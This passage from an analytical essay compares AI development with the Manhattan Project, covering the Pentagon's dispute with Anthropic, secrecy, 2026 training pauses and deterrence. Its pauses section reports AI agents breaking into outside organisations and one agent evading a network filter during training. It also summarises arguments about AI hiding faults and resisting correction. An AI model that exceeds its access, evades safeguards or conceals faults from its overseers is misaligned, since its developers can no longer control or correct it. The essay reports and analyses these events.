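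The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) that the court would probably agree.

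### Torenberg's bomb company

In March, when the dispute was still new, *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) compared Anthropic to a private company with an atomic bomb. In its hypothetical, set in mid-1945, President Truman expects enormous casualties if he invades Japan. Robert Oppenheimer, who runs a venture-backed fast food and weapons company called the McBombalds Corporation, telephones and offers to sell him two finished bombs, with conditions. Truman may demonstrate one over an uninhabited area, but the bombs will disarm themselves near a population centre. McBombalds keeps its own arsenal without that restriction and asks Truman to trust its executives.

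Torenberg argues that if AI is what Amodei thinks it is, the United States is now in Truman's position. In that case, he says, the weapon exists and the only remaining choice is whom to trust with its military use. He admits the government will not always be the most responsible owner, but says anyone who objects to its control must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

He published this on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where he works. The firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the weapons maker Anduril, which could all gain if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and favoured suppliers that accept its terms. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, complained in 2024 that Biden officials had threatened to control AI as the government had once controlled physics. His position and Andreessen's are compatible if private firms build AI and the state alone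 decides how to fight with it. The Pentagon buys aircraft this way, but Congress treated the bomb differently in 1946, when it banned private ownership of fissionable material.

The financial interest doesn't refute the argument, which is strong on one point: even narrow conditions give a company some say over how a commander uses a weapon. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues similarly that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. If one company really had the only superweapon, few people would want that company to decide when the country could use it.

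The comparison fits Anthropic's actual terms less well, because McBombalds refuses the one use Truman most wants. A company that sold Truman both bombs on condition that a person chose the targets would be closer to the two exceptions Amodei describes. Amodei had already said in February that military decisions belong to the government, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The appeals court's evidence is in tension with that claim, though a company may distinguish objecting to an operation from saying that it breaks a contract. The two sides also disagree about how narrow the limits are. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, describes them as also covering weapons development and battlefield management.

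Torenberg's premise is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic, since Truman would hardly have forbidden the Army to use the bombs. According to Amodei, the Pentagon did threaten to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. He called this inconsistent with the threat to designate the company a supply chain risk, since one treated Claude as essential and the other treated it as a danger. The two descriptions could both be true, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but Hegseth had to choose a remedy and he chose exclusion. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it said the case was about "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.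 A court might describe a dispute over fuel or satellite links in much the same way.

The dispute has also made an AI company's warnings somewhat better evidence that it believes them. In November, a brief supporting the Pentagon used Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI against the company (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A chief executive who calls AI dangerous may attract investors, but he now also gives the government an argument for taking control away from him. If a company stops giving such warnings, though, it may only be following its lawyers' advice.

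### A technology to be used widely

Wang thinks the United States should "win the AI future" by building more power plants, reviving its factories and helping companies and workers use AI, rather than by trying to cross a finish line first. People who see AI as a general-purpose technology would want it sold widely and adopted quickly, and would keep only particular military applications secret.

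Most US government policy on AI fits this view. The government promotes exports, has loosened the chip controls and leaves the industry in private hands. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" also fits, since the Pentagon wanted a tool for many jobs and had not yet decided on all of them. Disbelief alone would explain the lack of secrecy but not the enormous private investment. Companies that expect AI to spread through the economy have reason both to invest and to sell openly.

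Other conduct fits less well with the idea that officials think of AI as they think of electricity. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the risk of not being first is high, but Britain's experience with military electrification shows that a country that came second with the electric motor could still use it better. The government's classified tests of new models also suggest that officials expect some sudden dangers, though they may expect them only in cybersecurity and see the rest of AI as similar to electricity.

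Export controls are weak evidence for either explanation. An official who feared a superweapon would keep the best chips from China, but so would one who expected AI to gradually make Chinese factories and armies more productive. The price at which officials would lift the controls is stronger evidence, and 25% of the proceeds from chip sales is very little to accept if those chips could help China build a weapon capable of subduing the United States.

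### Fear of losing control

Groves meant his rules to keep a secret from enemies. If the main danger is the AI itself, the same rules could make a disaster more likely. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo bases his case for openness partly on the difference between faults in an AI's goals that leave it willing to be corrected and faults that lead it to hide them and resist repair. Once an AI is more capable than its makers and has access to most of their systems, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few such faults.

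He compares this with rocketry. SpaceX's engineers have reliable laws of physics and detailed simulations, but their new rocket kept blowing up. They could find the fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws to predict what goals a system will acquire in training, and they may not get another try if an AI conceals its faults.

The formula for leaks applies here too. If n people examine a system and each independently has a probability d of noticing a hidden fault, then

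P(someone notices) = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of catching the fault, 30 people have a 26% chance of catching it, and a thousand are almost certain to. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who see the work, which lowers both the chance that a secret gets out and the chance that anyone finds the fault. The formula overstates the benefit of openness, because outside researchers share many methods and blind spots and may see less than the staff do.

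Kokotajlo also fears that a few people could use an AGI that obeyed them to take over the government. He expects company leaders to share the secret with the president, partly so that the White House would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. A commenter on his post objected that openness would not prevent such a takeover, because the government might respond to the news by seizing the project. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that objection more plausible, since it shows how far officials will go in a contract dispute.

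### The pauses of 2026

If fear of losing control guides the companies, they should sometimes stop work when a system misbehaves, even if that reduces their lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, after an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models.

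The Manhattan Project never paused in this way. Kokotajlo recalls that some of its physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. Work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although the project's original reason was fear of a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos some months earlier, when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but hardly anyone followed him.

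The pauses suggest that the companies fear accidents with their own systems, and that they did not think a delay of a few weeks would give a rival a decisive weapon. Neither inference is very strong. A two-week pause uses up only about a thirteenth of a six-month lead. OpenAI's lawyers and customers would have wanted a pause even if nobody there feared a catastrophe, because its agents had just attacked another company. A pause before any accident, or one long enough to let a rival catch up, would be better evidence.

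Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised to match that. The cautious company in the table would do the same, acting alone where that requires little sacrifice and asking for an agreement on the rest.

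Groves never suggested that American and German scientists should slow down together. The nearest wartime parallel was in 1944, when Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before an arms race began. They refused and wanted him watched in case he leaked secrets. Amodei, by contrast, could publish his proposal in peacetime and stay in charge of his company.

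Even Amodei, however, fears a rival's AI as well as losing control of the technology. In his February statement he wrote that he believed deeply in using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He supports strict export controls on chips, and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is the company's own figure, but one would expect such a sacrifice from somebody who thinks a rival's AI could be dangerous. Fear of losing control also explains little about the federal government, whose leaders speak mostly of staying ahead.

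### Is it still 1940?

It may also be too soon to look for a Manhattan Project for AI. The American government did little about fission for two years. Then the British MAUD report gave it figures to act on, and Groves was in charge of the American project within about a year after the report reached Washington. Nobody has given the government a comparable estimate for a decisive AI system. Berg and Ho calculated how much computing power a national project could buy, but they did not claim to know how much would be decisive.

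If AI is at the same stage, secrecy and public spending should grow as its military value becomes clearer. Security at the leading companies has become stricter since 2024, and the government now has classified tests and a task force. But the Trump administration loosened policy while models were improving quickly, dropping the planned controls on model weights in 2025 and then letting Nvidia sell better chips to China. The two cases also differ in that American physicists stopped publishing before their government was convinced, whereas AI researchers withhold their methods mostly because their employers want to stay ahead of competitors.

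Anyone who says it is still early should say when it will stop being early, because otherwise no amount of openness could count against the claim. Aschenbrenner did give a date, and his version will have failed if there is no government project of any kind by the end of 2028.

### Why a believer might not copy the Manhattan Project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the assumption behind all of this, that a government convinced of the superweapon claim would want a crash programme. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for dominance through AI, with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They think this threat is already a deterrent because such sabotage is relatively easy. They call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. A Manhattan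 Project for AI could therefore provoke rivals into destroying it.

The fission record supports part of this argument, because fear of a German bomb did lead to attacks on Germany's programme. Norwegian commandos working with the British damaged the heavy-water plant at Vemork in February 1943, and American aircraft bombed it that November. The Allies could attack the plant because they knew where it was. German aircraft could not reach Oak Ridge, and the Germans didn't know what it was for. A data centre that uses several gigawatts of electricity is much harder to hide, and Chinese intelligence would look for it.

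Threatening sabotage has its own dangers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* praises the paper for starting a necessary debate, but objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. Threats of sabotage can also fail like other threats of preventive war. A government that suspects a secret programme might strike too early, and one that feels safe behind its defences might not be deterred.

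*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, raises a similar worry that an all-out race is dangerous when states expect the first one to get AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough weapons left to strike back, which reduces the pressure to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rapidly changing military uses of AI. They aim to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

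*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard's campaign and Daniel Ellsberg's work as a nuclear analyst, argues that both men helped to speed up dangerous developments in response to a race that existed mostly in American minds. It advises AI experts to check that they are really in a race, and to be careful when somebody stresses secrecy. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, because he could not have known that Germany would decide against a full-scale programme in 1942. But by 1944 American officials had agents looking for evidence of a German bomb, and the officials kept accelerating the project as that evidence grew weaker.

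These arguments make the absence of a crash programme weaker evidence against belief in superintelligence. A president who accepted them might be a believer and still spend public money on defences and resilience instead. But he would want American model weights to be hard to steal, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep advanced chips from spreading. Careless security and chip sales to China therefore remain evidence against belief, whichever strategy a believer prefers.

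### Observations that would separate the explanations

More capital spending or more private secrecy would not help an observer choose between the explanations, because nearly all five predict them. The following events would reveal more:

| Observation | More likely if decision-makers | Less likely if they |
|---|---|---|
| Congress allows companies to agree on a slower pace, and they quickly do | Believe but could not act alone, or fear losing control | Do not believe, or mainly want wide use |
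| The companies share safety results with each other and the public but keep their methods secret | Fear losing control | Fear only a rival's weapon |
| The companies pool their security and hide what their newest models can do | Fear a rival's weapon | Fear losing control more |
| The government gives up profitable chip sales to China without an accident or a war | Have begun to believe | Mainly want wide use |
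| The government pays for a data centre that could resist a foreign state's best spies | Have begun to believe | Do not believe |

The first row depends on an agreement that each company can check, because believers who distrust one another would keep racing if they had only a promise. The failure of an agreement without inspectors would therefore be weak evidence. If the companies had legal permission and reliable inspections and still refused to slow down, it would be much harder to argue that only their rivals had stopped them from doing so.

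Disbelief and earliness are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a government that is not yet convinced behaves like one that never will be. They differ in how the government responds to a shock. Suppose an AI system disables a well-defended military network in a test, and officials confirm privately that no known defence would have stopped it. If officials had simply not been convinced yet, secrecy and spending should rise within about a year, as they did after the MAUD report. If they accept the result but continue to sell the chips that made it possible, they probably don't regard the technology as a superweapon.

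Private records could resolve more of this question than any of these events. Historians know what Groves believed about Oppenheimer because they have his order. The lawsuits over Anthropic have already revealed part of the Pentagon's reasoning, and an official memorandum comparing Claude with other suppliers' models would show whether the Pentagon thought it could replace Claude. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A listed company has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading. If Anthropic's executives warn the public about a weapon that could decide wars, the same warning should appear in the company's risk disclosures and in the minutes of meetings about spending on the weapon's security.
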